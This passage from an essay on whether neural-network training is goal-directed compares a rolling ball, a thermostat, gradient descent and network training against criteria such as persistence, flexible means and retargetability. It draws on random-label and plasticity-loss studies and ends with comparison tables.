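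Training is therefore persistent, at least against these disturbances, but so is the ball within its basin.

### Getting round obstacles

Catapults look more like flexible means, since the loss rises before it falls. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*. They used Muon, an optimizer that reshapes each matrix of gradients so that it moves the weights about equally in many directions, and raised the step size on partly trained language models with 22 million and 130 million parameters. The loss could rise at first but end lower on held-out text than it would have without the change.

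James's frog also swims away from the air before reaching it. But here the researchers raised the step size, and in ordinary training a schedule set in advance raises it whether or not there is an obstacle. The update depends only on gradients at the present position and, with momentum, at earlier ones, so changing the landscape beyond the next ridge would not change the next step. A rise in loss also need not lead anywhere better. The two-weight network's loss went from nearly zero to 0.85 and back.

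Noise can move training away from some points where plain gradient descent would stop, but not from all of them. When both weights of the two-weight network are 0, every training example gives a gradient of zero, so no mini-batch can move them. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) notes that stochastic gradient descent can get stuck along degenerate directions, roughly those in which the loss is too flat to guide it.

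### Training on random labels

The best-known experiment on changing the target is in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). The researchers replaced the labels of CIFAR-10 images with random ones, so that a photograph of a frog might be labeled "truck". They left the step sizes and other settings unchanged. Stochastic gradient descent still fitted the training labels perfectly, and did so quickly once it began to make progress. The researchers also varied the proportion of labels they randomized. As it approached 100%, the error on new images approached 90%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes.

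Replacing every CIFAR-10 label changes at most about 0.03% of the data, since an image takes up 3,072 bytes and its label one. But it also reshapes the loss across the whole parameter space, like rebuilding the valley under the ball. Whether training counts as retargetable depends on whether we describe this as a small change to the data or a large change to the loss. Even on the first, more favourable description, the funnel with a swivelling spout is retargetable too.

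The experiment also narrows down what the goal could be. Training fits the labels it receives, true or not, so "learning to recognize images" describes what the engineers want better than what the process does. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses, these networks can fit random labels, so low training error alone cannot explain why they do well on new images after training on true labels. Something besides the loss must help determine which of the many low-loss settings training reaches.

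### Changing the target during a run

A retargetable system should remain equally effective after its target changes. Training that starts afresh on new labels largely passes this test, but training that has already run for a long time may not. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) trained networks on randomly labelled images, then on fresh images with either real or new random labels. The first round of training sometimes helped the second and sometimes hurt it. The researchers attribute the harm to the networks' later layers becoming too specialized.

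Machine-learning researchers use "loss of plasticity" for a more general decline, in which a network becomes worse at learning from new data after long training. This is unrelated to the plasticity philosophers discuss, which is reaching an end by flexible means. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) tests whether a model that has already had long training can still improve on new data within a fixed training budget. Dohare and co-workers (2024) instead measured learning as each new task arrived, which requires the tasks to be equally difficult.

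The decline takes two forms. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) distinguishes a network that can no longer lower the new loss from one that lowers it but does badly on unseen examples. One suggested cause is that the parameters grow, so a step of the same size changes the network less. The paper finds that raising the step size again can restore much of the network's ability to learn. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that the problem is smaller when tasks change gradually, and that most earlier work had assumed abrupt changes.

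On this test, real neural-network training can do worse than much simpler systems. For example, a ball rolls just as well after someone reshapes its valley a thousand times, and turning a thermostat's dial does not make it harder to turn again.

### Labels, records and predictions

The labels are the best candidate for a representation of the goal. They guide every update, they stay the same while the parameters change, and replacing them changes the target. They resemble the setting on a thermostat's dial in these respects, and they face the same objection, that only people treat them as standing for anything. The value of the loss is a weaker candidate because the update does not use it, just as in the square-root program.

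Some accounts of agency require a record of the past. Momentum gives training such a record by keeping a running total of earlier gradients, but a rolling ball's speed reflects earlier pushes in much the same way.

The remaining test is whether "training seeks low loss" predicts anything that the update rule does not. The phrase is a useful summary, since nobody can follow billions of parameters by hand, but "the loss usually falls over a long run" is just as short and makes the same prediction. The goal description can also mislead. It suggests that the two-weight network will stay near (2, 0.5), whereas comparing the curvature with 2/η correctly predicts that it will leave.

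### The conditions side by side

The tables apply each condition to four systems. "Contested" marks a cell where writers disagree or where the verdict depends on how we describe the system.

| System | Descends a quantity | Persistence | Correction independent of disturbance | Flexible means | Retargetability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Yes: friction lowers its energy | Yes: it returns after a nudge | Contested: physics fixes the force, unless the valley's shape may vary | No: a barrier stops it | No: someone must reshape the valley |
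| Thermostat | Contested: yes if the temperature settles, no if it cycles | Yes: it makes up for lost heat | Yes: only its wiring links the heater to the reading | Contested: it copes with many starting temperatures but has one method | Yes: a dial changes the target |
| Gradient descent on a fixed function | Yes, if the step size is below 2/β | Yes, within the basin | Contested: only the program links step to error, but this is also true of a simulated marble | No: it stops at the first minimum it settles in | Contested: changing one constant also reshapes the function |
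| Neural-network training | Contested: the loss falls over long periods but not at every step | Yes: it recovers from many disturbances, though not from all pruning | Contested: as for a fixed function | Contested: the loss can rise before it falls, but the rule does not look ahead | Contested: new labels change the target, but long training can make it less effective |

| System | Responds to consequences | Represents its goal | Selected or learned | Good for something | Maintains itself | Goal improves prediction |
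|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Contested: no, except under a coarse description | No: nothing in it stands for the bottom | No: it rolls because of the slope | No, unless someone uses it | No: it lasts without doing anything | No: physics predicts its path |
| Thermostat | Contested: no, unless its designers count as part of it | Contested: the dial may have meaning only for people | Contested: designers selected it, but it learned nothing | Yes: people want the warmth | No: it does not rebuild itself | Contested: both descriptions are about equally simple |
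| Gradient descent on a fixed function | Contested: a single step does not, but a whole run may | Contested: algebra can remove the constant that stands for the target | Contested: people chose the rule, but the rule learned nothing | Yes, if someone wants the answer | No: people supply the computer and its power | No: the rule is short and exact |
| Neural-network training | Contested: as for a fixed function | Contested: the labels guide it, but may have meaning only for people | Contested: people chose the rule, and only the network learns | Yes: engineers want the trained network | No: people supply the computer and its power | Contested: it summarizes the trend but can mispredict the path |
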